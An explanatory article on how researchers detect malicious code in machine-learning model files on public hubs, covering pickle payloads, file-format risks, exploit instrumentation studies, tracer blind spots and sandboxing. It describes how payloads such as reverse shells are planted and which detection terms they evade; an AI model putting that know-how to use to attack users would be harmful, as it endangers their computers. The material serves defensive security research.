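# Running Untrusted AI Models to See What They Do: How Researchers Measure Malicious Behaviour in Models on Public Hubs

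## What can a downloaded model do to the computer that loads it?

Dynamic analysis is a computer security technique in which researchers load an untrusted machine-learning model inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits any damage, and record what the model does to the computer around it. They use that record to decide whether the model is malicious. A model counts as malicious here if it does something like send the user's passwords to a stranger, but not if it only gives wrong answers.

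The technique is useful because few people train the models they use. Most download them from model hubs, public sites where anyone can upload or download trained models. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) counted 752,269 models on Hugging Face, the largest hub, in July 2024. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) compared five of the main hubs in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. By then Hugging Face had more than 2.1 million models, and it was the only one of the five that documented any scanning of uploaded models.

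A model is mostly a very large table of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. To use the weights, a computer also needs an architecture, which describes what calculations to perform with them and in what order. A model artifact, the file that a user downloads, may hold both or only the weights. If it holds both, a framework (a software library such as PyTorch or TensorFlow) can rebuild the whole working model with one command. Programmers call this rebuilding deserialization.

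Researchers constantly invent new model architectures and write them in ordinary Python. A file format flexible enough to restore any of them must be able to make the loading program find and run code, and an attacker can use the same mechanism to run malicious code.

### How a pickle file calls a function

Pickle, Python's built-in storage format, is the clearest case. PyTorch's save command, `torch.save`, writes a pickle inside a ZIP archive. Comments in Python's source code define a pickle as a program for a "virtual pickle machine". The file is a sequence of opcodes, short codes that each stand for one instruction. The machine executes each opcode once, in order, until it reaches one named STOP. It keeps its working objects on a stack, where instructions add and remove items at the top, and keeps objects it will need more than once in a numbered store called the memo.

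The machine has no loops, no conditions and no arithmetic, so it looks too feeble to hurt anyone. Two opcodes change that. GLOBAL looks up a function or class by name in the Python installation on the user's computer, importing a module if necessary. REDUCE takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function with those arguments, and puts the result back. Here is a harmless pickle that greets whoever loads it:

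| Step | Opcode | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GLOBAL | Looks up Python's built-in `print` function | `print` |
| 2 | SHORT_BINUNICODE | Adds the text "hello" | `print`, "hello" |
| 3 | TUPLE1 | Wraps the text as a list of one argument | `print`, ("hello") |
| 4 | REDUCE | Calls `print` with "hello", so the word appears on the screen | `None`, the empty value that `print` returns |
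| 5 | STOP | Hands over the top object and ends | nothing |

The greeting appears while the file is still loading. The user asked for a model and got a function call.

REDUCE has a legitimate use. According to Python's *pickle* documentation, a class can define a `__reduce__` method that returns a function and a set of arguments, and calling the function with those arguments recreates the stored object. Finding REDUCE in a file therefore doesn't show that the file is malicious. That depends on which function REDUCE calls and with what arguments.

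Pickle stores functions by name, without their code, so an attacker can only name functions that the victim's computer already has. This does little to limit the attacker, because every Python installation includes a function that passes commands to the operating system and another that executes any text as Python code. The attacker can store instructions as text in the file and name a function that runs them. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates this with a harmless message. Security researchers call such hidden instructions a payload.

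Python's developers do not treat this as a bug to fix. In version 2.3, they removed the checks on what a pickle could call and noted in the source code that nobody had done enough security analysis to vouch for pickles from untrusted parties. In the current documentation, they warn users to "only unpickle data you trust."

### What the other formats can execute

Joblib is a common format for models made with the scikit-learn library, and dill can store more kinds of Python object than pickle can. Both extend pickle, so an attacker can plant a payload in either the same way as in a pickle file, as Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) note in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*.

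| Format | What the file holds | Can the file run code? |
|---|---|---|
| `torch.save`, loaded in full | Whole model, as a pickle | Yes, during loading |
| `torch.save`, loaded with `weights_only` | Weights, as a pickle | Only permitted functions, unless the loader has a flaw |
| joblib, dill | Almost any Python object, as an extended pickle | Yes, during loading |
| Keras file with a Lambda layer | Architecture, weights and custom Python | Yes, unless Keras's safe mode blocks it |
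| TensorFlow SavedModel | Graph of operations, and weights | Yes, through operations that reach files or the network |
| ONNX | Graph of predefined operators, and weights | Unlikely |
| safetensors | Weights only | No |
| GGUF | Weights, with some description of the model | No known way |

PyTorch's `weights_only` setting still uses pickle but restricts what the loader can do. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki announced that the setting would become the default from version 2.6. The restricted loader imports no modules and calls only the functions and classes on an allowlist. This removes the easy attack, but OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists two in the loader itself. OSV's *PyTorch* entry from 2025 reports that a file could run code despite the setting. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026), a crafted file could corrupt the computer's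 memory, and perhaps run code that way, until version 2.10.0 fixed the fault.

Keras, a library for building neural networks, includes a convenience called a Lambda layer, which turns any Python function into a layer of the model. The saved file then contains compiled Python, so Keras's safe mode, on by default, refuses to load such layers. Keras's newer file type also describes the model's architecture in JSON, a plain text format for data. Digregorio and colleagues showed that this description can also be used to run code, though many users assume it is safe. JSON cannot execute anything itself, but theirs named an ordinary Python function where Keras expected a layer, and Keras imported the function and ran it. Version 3.9 closed that route. Until version 3.11.3, Keras also silently ignored the safe-mode setting when loading files in the older HDF5 format.

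TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores a graph of operations that the framework runs. TensorFlow's security policy says that models are programs and that using an untrusted one amounts to running untrusted code. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) lists standard operations that read files, write files and make network calls. An attacker can build a payload from these without including any Python.

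Researchers disagree about whether ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, is safe. Casey and colleagues class it as unsafe, while Zhao and colleagues found no way to inject code into it. The attack that Casey and colleagues describe hides a payload in the file's metadata, the notes that accompany a model. Loading the file in the usual way would not run the payload; the victim, or a script that the attacker supplies, has to extract and run it. It seems fairer to call that an attack by script, but anyone who estimates the share of hub models in unsafe formats has to choose between the two ratings.

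Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed, stores numbers and a short index to them, with no functions for the loader to call. PyTorch's *Security Policy* rates it the safest choice but also the most restricted. In Zhao and colleagues' assessment, GGUF, which people use mainly to run large language models, also has no known route for injected code.

A model repository can be dangerous even when its weights file is safe. The user also needs Python code that defines the model's architecture, and the model's author may supply it in the same repository. PyTorch Hub normally works this way. Its load command downloads a repository and runs the code in it with no automatic security check. If the user runs a malicious script from the repository, a model stored as safetensors is as dangerous as one stored as a pickle.

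### When the code runs

A payload can act at different phases of a model's use. During loading, the framework reads the artifact and rebuilds the model in memory. A pickle payload runs in this phase, so the attacker may control the machine before the user gives the model any input. During inference, the model takes inputs and produces outputs. A file-reading operation in a SavedModel graph may do nothing until this phase, when the framework executes the graph. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) adds a training phase, in which a user adjusts the weights further, and an attack could start then too. A researcher who only loads a model can therefore miss payloads that act during inference or training.

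### The attacker and the victim

Studies in this field use much the same threat model, a description of what the attacker wants and can do. An attacker with no prior access to the victim's computer uploads a harmful artifact to a hub, disguised as a useful model, or sends it to the victim directly. When the victim downloads and loads the model, the payload runs with the privileges of whoever started the program. It can read any file that person can read, send files elsewhere, or open a connection through which the attacker types commands. None of this requires an administrator's password, and a user's own account usually holds plenty worth stealing.

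Zhao and colleagues describe two ways attackers can look trustworthy. They can use leaked credentials to enter a trusted author's account, or register abandoned names that once belonged to well-known organisations. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, also assume that the attacker knows the weaknesses of the hub's scanners and can test a file against them before uploading it. That seems realistic, since several of the scanners are free to download.

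A backdoor in a model's weights affects its predictions, not the computer that loads it. For example, someone could train an image classifier to recognise road signs correctly, except that a small yellow sticker makes it read "stop" as "speed limit". The model may be stored in an ordinary safetensors file, and loading it does not change the computer. A record of the model's interactions with the operating system would not reveal the backdoor. The methods for finding malicious payloads do not look for such backdoors, so a model that passes all of them may still contain one.

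### Reading the file and running it

Researchers look for a payload in two ways. Static analysis inspects a model's files without running them, while dynamic analysis runs the model and observes what it does, usually through system calls. A program has to go through the operating system to reach the disk or the network, and each request it makes is a system call. The recorded sequence of calls is called a trace.

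Python's *pickletools* module can list the opcodes in the pickle that prints "hello" without executing them. A static tool can therefore find the name `print`, the text "hello" and a REDUCE opcode that calls `print` on that text, without printing anything. A dynamic tool would load the file, which prints the greeting, and record the system call that writes "hello" to the screen. It would also record many other system calls. Ali and Case point out that a single PyTorch load command can produce thousands, most of them routine work by the framework and its supporting software.

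If the pickle instead named a function that prints the greeting only on Fridays, a trace made on a Tuesday would contain no greeting, but the static tool would still find the function's name. The name is useful only if the tool has a record of what the function does, and it may not have one for a function from an obscure library. A trace made on a Friday would show the greeting whatever the function's name was.

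### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Both kinds of tool make mistakes, and researchers use a few measures to count them. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, a tool examines 1,000 models, 10 of which are malicious.

| | Tool flags the model | Tool passes the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 8 true positives | 2 false negatives | 10 |
| Benign | 20 false positives | 970 true negatives | 990 |
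| Total | 28 | 972 | 1,000 |

A true positive is a malicious model that the tool flags, and a false positive is a benign model that it flags by mistake. The measures follow from the table:

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all models that are malicious | 10 / 1,000 | 1% |
| Recall | Share of malicious models that the tool flags | 8 / 10 | 80% |
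| Precision | Share of flagged models that are malicious | 8 / 28 | 29% |
| False-positive rate | Share of benign models that the tool flags | 20 / 990 | 2% |

Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse. In this example, 20 of the 28 alarms (71%) are false, so precision is 29%, but the false-positive rate is 2%.

All four also depend on how the researcher defines "malicious". Casey and colleagues count any model that performs a dangerous operation, such as opening a network connection or running a command. Ali and Case require an observable harmful action. A proof-of-concept payload, which only shows that code can run, might count under one definition but not the other, so the same tool would get different scores.

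Prevalence has the largest effect, and it is the only factor the tool's designer cannot improve. If the tool scans 100,000 models, of which 10 are malicious, with the same recall and false-positive rate as in the table, it still catches 8 but also flags about 2,020 benign models. Precision drops from 29% to 0.4%, and someone has to check about 250 false alarms for each malicious model found.

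## How did the first large exploit instrumentation study work, and what did it show?

In October 2024, Casey and colleagues published a large test of how easily an attacker could turn popular Hugging Face models into malicious ones. They used exploit instrumentation, which means inserting a harmless payload into a real model, loading it, and checking whether the payload ran. It ran in 96% of the files they tried. They also built a tool that records what a model does while it loads, and used it to search 12,973 models, of which they found 14 that somebody had already made malicious.

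The 96% describes what an attacker could do to a model, so it does not mean that most of Hugging Face is infected. Somebody had actually done it in 14 cases.

Digregorio and colleagues call this the first large-scale exploit instrumentation study of Hugging Face models, although Zhao and colleagues had released a large search for malicious models a month earlier. Researchers who built tracing tools in 2026 used Digregorio's study as their point of comparison and tried to solve several of its problems.

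### Which models they tested

Casey and colleagues started with a list of all 555,755 model repositories on Hugging Face on 18 March 2024. Downloading and testing them all would have taken too much computing, so they kept the 4,023 most downloaded, less than 1% of the total.

They describe this sample as large enough for 98% confidence with a 2% margin of error. That claim rests on a standard survey formula. If someone draws *n* items at random, and a share *p* of them has some property, then:

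margin of error = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The value of *z* depends on the confidence level and is about 2.33 for 98%. The margin is widest when *p* is one half, so researchers use one half when they don't know *p* in advance. For 4,023 repositories, the formula gives 2.33 × √(0.25 / 4,023), or about 1.8 percentage points, which is within the stated 2%.

The formula is valid only if every repository had the same chance of selection, but repositories outside the top 4,023 had no chance. The results therefore describe the most popular models, and the margin of error does not cover the other 551,732 repositories. The study reports most of its results as shares of files, and each repository held between five and six model files on average. Files in the same repository often share a format, so they provide less information than the same number of independent files would.

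How much this matters depends on the question. Researchers measuring what people are exposed to should probably start with popular models, because an unsafe format matters more in a file that millions of people load. Those trying to find attackers should look elsewhere, because a malicious model from a new account starts with no downloads, and other users may report it before it gets many.

### How they identified unsafe formats

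The researchers copied the 4,023 repositories and searched them for files with any of 16 extensions, such as `.bin`, `.pkl`, `.h5` and `.safetensors`. The extension alone doesn't identify a file's format. Ali and Case point out that a `.bin` file may be a bare pickle, a pickle inside a ZIP archive, or an archive in TorchScript, a PyTorch format for models that can run without Python.

So Casey and colleagues also used rules about the bytes inside each file. Many formats begin with a fixed signature. An HDF5 file normally starts with a special byte and "HDF", a file from the NumPy number library with a special byte and "NUMPY", and a ZIP archive usually with "PK". Pickles are less distinctive, but newer ones begin with a byte that introduces the pickle version, and all end with the STOP opcode, which is a full stop.

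They found 22,834 model files and classed the formats of 13,466 (59%) as unsafe. They use "unsafe" broadly, rating only safetensors as safe among the eight formats in their table.

NumPy files make up 2,357 of the 13,466. They usually store plain arrays of numbers. A NumPy file can contain a pickle if the array holds other Python objects, but since 2019 NumPy has not loaded such arrays unless the user explicitly allows it. Counting NumPy files as safe would reduce the unsafe share from 59% to 49%. The list of extensions also leaves out GGUF, a safer format already in use by then. Including it would have lowered the share further, though perhaps not by much among the most popular models in early 2024.

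A later survey suggests that the overall picture was right. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads and found that 44.9% contained a pickle model in March 2025. About 21% offered a model only as a pickle. These are percentages of repositories, not files, so they are not directly comparable with the 59%. The survey also found that people who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle beside it, so the risk can remain after a repository adopts the safe format.

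### How they planted a payload

Knowing that a format can run code is different from making it do so in thousands of real files. For each file in a format that their tool supported, the researchers went through the same steps:

1. Identify the format of the copied file.
2. Insert a payload that writes a small file to the disk.
3. Load the altered model.
4. Check whether the small file has appeared.

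This is a good test because the file's presence shows that the payload ran. Writing a small file also does no damage, and the researchers altered their own copies of the models, so the originals on the hub were unchanged.

In a pickle, the extra GLOBAL and REDUCE instructions come before the ones that build the model, so the pickle machine runs the payload first and then builds the model as usual. The payload's return value stays on the stack beneath the model, but STOP returns only the top object. The user receives a working model, with no obvious sign that anything else happened.

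ONNX and TorchScript files needed a different method, so Casey and colleagues put the payload in the metadata, where it does nothing unless the victim or the attacker's script extracts and runs it.

For HDF5 files, which Keras uses, they describe an attack through a Lambda layer. In Keras versions above 2.13, the script that loads the model must contain the layer's function, so the attacker would again have to supply a script. They left HDF5 and NumPy files out of the exploitation test.

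That left 10,528 files. The payload ran in 10,096 of them, or 96%, and failed in 432.

### What the 96% means

The 96% is the share of files that someone could rewrite to run a payload. It does not mean that anyone had attacked those files. Similarly, someone could add a malicious macro to nearly every spreadsheet in an office because the format allows it, even if the accountants who made the spreadsheets were honest.

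A figure near 100% is expected for pickles, because anyone who can edit a pickle file can add a function call to it, whatever the model's size or purpose. The 432 failures are therefore more likely to reflect problems with particular files or with the tool than any protection in the models. This is an inference, but an ordinary pickle has no obvious feature that would block the payload.

Python's documentation had warned about untrusted pickles for years, but many developers used them anyway. Casey and colleagues showed that the attack was practical on thousands of files that people were downloading, and that a researcher could automate it.

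The ONNX and TorchScript successes are weaker evidence, because loading those files does not run the payload. They show that metadata can carry a payload, as can almost any file with room for text. The 96% figure combines them with pickles that run a payload as soon as they load, so it overstates how many files could harm someone who only loads a model.

The test also covers only the final stage of an attack. The attacker must first either persuade the victim to choose a disguised model or intercept a download and substitute another file. The study did not measure how often either would work.

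Since the study, PyTorch has also made `weights_only` the default setting. Repeating the experiment with it should give a much lower figure for PyTorch pickles, unless someone finds another flaw in the restricted loader.

But the default protects only people who keep it. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickles and found that 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that the restricted loader could not open. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. The maintainers of flair, a library for analysing text, turn the restriction off so that their own models will load, and flair users may never learn that the setting exists.

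### What Hugging Face's scanner flagged

Casey and colleagues next compared their list of unsafe files with the warnings on Hugging Face. The hub's scanner flagged files that used potentially unsafe pickle-based methods, but users could still download them. Of the 13,466 files in formats the researchers considered unsafe, the scanner had flagged 5,137 and missed 8,329.

The study's summary is wrong to describe all 8,329 files as exploited, because that number includes the NumPy and HDF5 files, which the researchers never tried to exploit.

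| Files in formats classed as unsafe | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged by the scanner | 5,137 |
| Not flagged: NumPy | 2,357 |
| Not flagged: HDF5 | 581 |
| Not flagged: formats in the exploitation test | 5,391 |
| Total | 13,466 |

The payload failed in 432 files. Even if the scanner had flagged none of those, at least 4,959 of the 5,391 unflagged files must have run it. The researchers therefore exploited between 4,959 and 5,391 files that the scanner had not flagged. Even the lower figure is about half of all the files they exploited, which is a striking result.

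The scanner's flags applied to the original files on the hub, before the researchers added anything, so an unflagged file was normally an ordinary model with no payload to find. The comparison therefore does not measure how often the scanner misses payloads, which would require running it on the altered copies.

The comparison shows that a user who assumed an unflagged file was in a format that couldn't carry a payload would often have been wrong. And with 5,137 flags on popular models, almost all of them presumably benign, most users would learn to ignore the warning.

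### How they looked for models that were already malicious

To find real attacks, Casey and colleagues built a tool that Kellas and colleagues later named ModelTracer. It loads each model inside Docker, software that runs programs in isolated containers. It records Python activity with `sys.settrace`, a Python feature that reports what code is doing as it runs, and system calls with strace, a Linux program.

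The two records cover different things. A payload can have Python evaluate some text without making any request to the operating system, so strace would record nothing distinctive. Compiled code can contact another computer without running any Python that `sys.settrace` could report.

Once the model has loaded, ModelTracer searches the records for six terms:

| Term | Level | What it does | Possible use in an attack |
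|---|---|---|---|
| `socket` | Operating system | Creates an endpoint for communication | Preparing to contact another computer |
| `connect` | Operating system | Contacts a particular address | Sending stolen files or receiving commands |
| `execve` | Operating system | Starts a program | Opening a command shell |
| `chmod` | Operating system | Changes who may read, write or run a file | Making a downloaded program runnable |
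| `exec` | Python | Runs text as Python code | Running hidden instructions |
| `eval` | Python | Evaluates text as a Python expression | Running hidden instructions |

If any of the terms appears, the tool flags the model for a person to review. This is a denylist applied to behaviour. It doesn't determine why a call happened, so the reviewer has to work that out.

ModelTracer flagged 86 of the 12,973 models. The researchers judged 14 of these to be malicious and the other 72 to be false alarms, so the tool's precision was 16% (14 / 86). Its false-positive rate was about 0.6%, because it passed nearly all of the benign models. Ali and Case's criticism that 84% of the tool's alarms were false refers to its low precision.

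A reviewer can easily check 86 models, but the same rate of false alarms on a hub with 2.1 million models would produce about 11,700 false alarms. This projection is rough because the 12,973 models may not resemble the rest of the hub, but it explains why later researchers worked so hard on reducing false alarms.

### Why 72 harmless models opened a socket

All 72 false alarms came from software checking whether the computer it was running on supports IPv6, the newer of the internet's two address systems. Networking software often makes this check. One common way to do it in Python is to create a socket, attach it to an address that refers back to the same computer, and close it again. This sends nothing off the machine, but it leaves a `socket` call in the trace, so ModelTracer flags the model.

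A model that never uses the network can set off this test through the libraries Python imports to load it. When a pickle refers to a function or class from a library, Python imports that library, which may import several others, and one of these may check for IPv6 as it starts up. Digregorio and colleagues traced one ModelTracer alarm to such a chain. Loading a tweet sentiment classifier led Python to import Hugging Face's download library, which relied on a networking library that ran a socket test.

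The test set had wrongly labelled this model as malicious, although the researchers found no payload in it. The tool's false alarm would therefore have counted as a correct detection and improved its score.

A trace doesn't show whether the model's author, the framework or an indirect dependency was responsible for a system call. A simple rule to ignore sockets that refer only to the same computer would probably have removed all 72 false alarms, but the reviewer would need another exception when a different library triggered an alarm by doing something else harmless.

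Taken literally, the study's broad definition of malice would make all 72 models behind these false alarms malicious, because it counts opening a socket as a dangerous operation. But Casey and colleagues also say they were looking for models that act without the user's knowledge and try to affect the user in some way, which seems closer to the standard they applied when they reviewed the alarms.

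### What the 14 malicious models did

Nine of the 14 models contained almost the same reverse shell, a payload that connects from the victim's computer to the attacker's and lets the attacker type commands. The copies used different addresses and ports. Three other models opened a web browser, and the remaining two fit neither group.

Nine nearly identical payloads are weak evidence of nine attackers, because one person could have made all of them or several people could have copied an example. The security company JFrog had seen a similar pattern earlier in 2024. Its *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* describes a PyTorch model with a reverse shell, followed by further models with the same payload but different addresses.

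They suspected other researchers were responsible. The address in the first model belonged to a South Korean research network, and the page for one of the later models told people not to download it. To learn more, they set up a honeypot, a decoy computer with fake secrets, and connected it to the attacker's server. Nobody typed a command, and the connection ended after a day.

Such a model is dangerous even if its author was a researcher, because a working reverse shell gives control of the victim's computer to whoever runs the server at the other end. Users had reported another model from one of the same accounts as dangerous, and Hugging Face blocked it. JFrog argues that publishing a working exploit that connects to a real address breaks a basic rule of security research, whatever the author intended.

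The three models that opened a browser were probably proof-of-concept payloads, since JFrog gives opening a browser as an example of how researchers demonstrate a vulnerability without harming anyone. Excluding them leaves 11 models and lowers the share of malicious models from 0.11% to 0.08%. The share would fall further if the reverse shells also came from people testing the hub. Researchers can't tell whether they did from a trace, which records a model's attempt to give somebody control of the computer but not what that person planned to do with it.

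It is unclear what either percentage describes, because Casey and colleagues do not say where the 12,973 models came from. The number is close to the 13,466 files in unsafe formats, but it does not match that or any other total in the study. Finding 14 malicious models would be alarming if they all came from the 4,023 most popular repositories, but much less surprising if the researchers collected the models in some other way, perhaps by including ones that others had reported. The 0.11% rate therefore can't be applied to all of Hugging Face to estimate how many malicious models it has.

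### How many malicious models the tracer could have missed

The 14 malicious models are the ones ModelTracer caught. To look for any it missed, Casey and colleagues checked a random sample of 383 models and found no malicious ones.

This is reassuring, but 383 models is a small sample for such a rare problem. If a share *p* of all the models were malicious, the chance that all 383 sampled would be benign is about (1 − *p*)³⁸³. It falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.8%, so the sample gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.8% on the share of malicious models.

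The researchers do not make clear which set they drew the 383 from. If it was the 12,973 models they had traced, 0.8% is about 100 models. ModelTracer could have missed about 100 malicious models, and the check would still have had a one in twenty chance of finding none of them. In that case its recall would be 14 out of 114, or 12%. If it missed none, its recall would be 100%, so the check does little to narrow the estimate of recall.

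The number of models the tool missed may well be zero or close to it, so 100 is not a good estimate. But to show with the same confidence that the tool missed fewer models than it caught, the researchers would have needed to check about 2,500 models and find them all benign.

There is reason to expect ModelTracer to miss some malicious models, because none of its six search terms covers reading or writing files. Kellas and colleagues later found that it missed 40 of the 84 malicious models they tested, and they blame this limited list. A payload could overwrite a user's documents, or change the file that controls who may log in, without producing any of the six terms. The study's own test payload wrote a file. ModelTracer might have detected this payload if it used a command shell to write the file, because starting a shell requires `execve`, but it would not have detected the write itself.

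ModelTracer also stops monitoring once the model has loaded, so it cannot record a payload that runs only when the model receives its first input. It loads only the model artifact and does not run any Python scripts the author supplies in the same repository. Casey and Santos later joined a larger team to study those scripts. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examines models whose users must agree to run the author's code, usually by setting `trust_remote_code`.

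## How do researchers run an untrusted model and record what it does?

In 2026, three research groups described more elaborate systems than ModelTracer. Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun (2026) presented DynaHug in *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors*. Digregorio and colleagues built RE-MOAT, and Ali and Case built ModelShield.

Researchers follow much the same procedure in all of the studies. They download a model, identify its format, and choose a software environment that can load it. They isolate that environment, load the model, perhaps give it an input, and record its system calls. Afterwards they need to discard anything the model could have changed.

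| Tool | Isolation | Recorder | Phases it can record |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelTracer | Docker container | `sys.settrace` and strace | Loading |
| DynaHug | Docker container inside a cloud virtual machine | strace, mainly for counts | Loading |
| RE-MOAT | Container | Debugger built on ptrace | Loading and inference |
| ModelShield | Virtual machine | eBPF, with wrappers around framework functions | Loading and inference |

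### Downloading the model and identifying its format

The first obstacle is file size. ModelShield accepts files of up to 5 GB and stops each run after 300 seconds. Digregorio and colleagues set a limit of 16 GiB for their large scan. DynaHug estimates how much memory a file will need and skips it if loading would exhaust the machine. These scans therefore don't cover the largest files.

The researchers then need to know which framework function will open the file. ModelShield looks for a configuration file that names the framework, compares the file's extension with a list of 36 formats, and reads the first bytes if the extension is ambiguous. Some models are split across several files, such as a Keras architecture in JSON and its weights in HDF5, which ModelShield has to load in the right order.

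It also makes a few static checks before running anything. A file is suspicious if it is smaller than 1 KB, which leaves hardly any room for weights, or if it has an ordinary program embedded in it.

### Choosing an environment that can load it

A model made with one version of PyTorch may not load in another, or may need a library that the researcher hasn't installed. If loading fails early, the payload may never run. Casey and colleagues gave missing libraries and wrong versions as the main reason their test payload failed in 432 files.

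Ali and Case prepared five environments in advance, because building a separate one for every model would take too much time and storage, and many model authors don't list the libraries their models need. Two environments contain PyTorch, one in a current version and one in an older version. The other three are for TensorFlow with Keras, for scikit-learn and similar libraries, and for ONNX. The five environments cover 99.8% of the models Ali and Case scanned, and PyTorch alone accounts for 93%.

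The 99.8% refers to frameworks, so some of those models may still have lacked other libraries they needed. When Ali and Case tested ModelShield on 84 models that Kellas and colleagues had labelled malicious, five payloads failed because a package was missing, but ModelShield detected all five once the researchers installed the packages. It missed another four because they called Windows functions and its environments run Linux.

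For their large scan, Digregorio and colleagues installed only the main frameworks and their official companion libraries. They collected 88,789 artifacts and excluded the 10,815 (12%) that needed other software. This was sensible because a model that crashes before its payload runs can leave a clean trace, and the researchers would have counted it as benign.

The exclusion makes the remaining 77,974 artifacts less varied in behaviour than the hub as a whole, because a model with an obscure dependency is more likely to do something unusual but harmless. Some evidence suggests this matters little. For a smaller test on 334 models, the team installed ten extra dependencies by hand and didn't have to change its rules about normal behaviour.

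They suggest that a future system could detect missing libraries and install them automatically. It would have to install them inside the sandbox, because installing a Python package can also run code.

Researchers must also decide whether to leave the framework's protections on. Digregorio and colleagues turned off Keras's safe mode and PyTorch's `weights_only` setting, which would have blocked many payloads from running. Their traces therefore show what a model does to a user who has disabled them.

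### Isolating the model

The kernel is the core of an operating system, and it carries out the system calls that programs make. Types of sandbox differ mainly in whose kernel does this for the untrusted model.

A container gives a program its own view of files and processes, but the program's system calls still go to the host's kernel. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* documentation warns that the software that runs a container often has high privileges and access to most of the host kernel's system calls. A single flaw in that kernel could let the program escape the container.

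gVisor, an open-source sandbox, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, called the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program. If a model asks for its process number, for example, the Sentry answers from its own table and the host's kernel never receives the request. When the Sentry does need the host, it can make only a restricted set of calls.

A virtual machine runs a complete operating system, with its own kernel, on simulated hardware. Software called a hypervisor manages access to the real hardware.

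| Sandbox | What it shares with the host | What an escape requires | Cost to the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The kernel | A usable flaw in the host's kernel, or a careless setting | Low |
| gVisor | The kernel, but only through the Sentry's restricted calls | A flaw in the Sentry and another in the host's kernel | Slower for some uses, and some kernel features are missing |
| Virtual machine | The hardware, through the hypervisor | A flaw in the hypervisor or its supporting software | Reserved memory, and a full kernel to start |

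gVisor's developers call virtual machines the "gold standard" of isolation, despite having a rival product to promote. But in gVisor's *Security Model*, they caution that a virtual machine is only as safe as the software supporting it. The code that imitates hardware devices can be more complicated than a system call, and may have flaws of its own. None of the three reliably stops a program from inferring secrets through the processor it shares with others.

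Researchers can also combine sandboxes. Nambiar and colleagues ran their container inside a rented virtual machine, so a payload that escaped the container would still have been confined to the virtual machine. A container alone is probably adequate for most of the payloads researchers have described, which run commands or open connections without attacking the kernel. It would be riskier for a hub that automatically runs whatever strangers upload.

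The sandbox also affects where the researcher can record. A recorder on the host can observe a container's system calls directly. With gVisor, it would observe the Sentry's calls, which don't correspond one-to-one with the model's. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* describes a built-in way to record events inside the sandbox. OpenSSF's *Package Analysis*, a project that looks for malicious software packages, collects strace records and network traffic from programs running in gVisor.

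### Deciding what the payload can contact

Many payloads send or receive something over the network, so the researcher's network policy changes what appears in the trace.

The safest policy is to cut the network connection, so that a payload can read a password file but can't send it to anyone. gVisor has a setting for this, and its *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* policy treats any connection that gets out anyway as a security flaw. But many payloads stop when they fail to connect. Nambiar and colleagues describe a model whose pickle contains a short instruction to download more code from a text-sharing website and run it. Without a network, the researcher would see the attempt to reach the website but would not learn what the rest of the code does.

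A researcher can instead simulate the attacker's server. Ali and Case used a computer on their own network to do this when they tested four published TensorFlow attacks. The trace of one attack shows the whole theft, in which the model opened and read a private key used to log in to other computers, connected to the server, and sent data.

Nambiar and colleagues had a more practical reason to use a stand-in. A reverse shell waits for commands, so loading the model may never finish. They ran a small server that sent each reverse shell a command to exit.

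In both cases, the researchers chose the address the payload contacted. With a model from a hub, they would have to redirect traffic meant for an unknown server, and they couldn't imitate a second program that only the attacker has.

Allowing real connections can reveal the most. During Ali and Case's scan of Hugging Face, one model collected information about the computer and sent it to four outside addresses. But the attacker then learns that somebody has run the model, receives whatever the sandbox contains, and may be able to use the sandbox to attack other people. Ali and Case kept nothing sensitive in their virtual machines. Even with an open network, the record may be incomplete because the attacker may do nothing, as happened with JFrog's honeypot.

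### Recording what the model does

Casey and colleagues turned `sys.settrace` on just before loading each model and off just afterwards. Because the tracer runs in the same Python process as the payload, the payload could detect it or turn it off.

Their other recorder, strace, relies on ptrace, a Linux feature that lets one program inspect another. The kernel pauses the traced program at each system call while strace reads the call's name and arguments, such as the name of the file to open. This takes time because the computer has to switch between the two programs.

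Sandboxes that use ptrace to approve or block system calls have another weakness. gVisor's developers point out that one thread of the sandboxed program can change an argument after the sandbox checks it but before the kernel uses it. A recorder could presumably note the wrong file name for the same reason.

What researchers can learn from a run also depends on how much of the trace they keep. DynaHug normally keeps only a count of each system call, which is convenient for a statistical classifier. In one full record, a payload starts a program that prints a file of Amazon cloud secrets. The counts would include this as one more `execve` call, without identifying the program.

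RE-MOAT also uses ptrace, but it examines each system call's arguments as the call happens. On a laptop, this added between 0.001 and 3.2 seconds on average, depending on the framework and phase, plus 0.1 to 2.3 seconds of preparation. The loading delay grew with model size because reading a larger file takes more system calls. Model size made little difference to the delay during inference because multiplying matrices doesn't require system calls.

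ModelShield uses eBPF, which lets an administrator run small programs inside the Linux kernel whenever a chosen event occurs. The kernel checks these programs before running them and strictly limits their size and memory, so ModelShield's programs record only basic facts about each system call. A separate program outside the kernel does most of the interpretation.

A `read` call identifies a file only by a number, so the eBPF program stores each file's number and path in a table when a process opens it. The program can then look up the path later.

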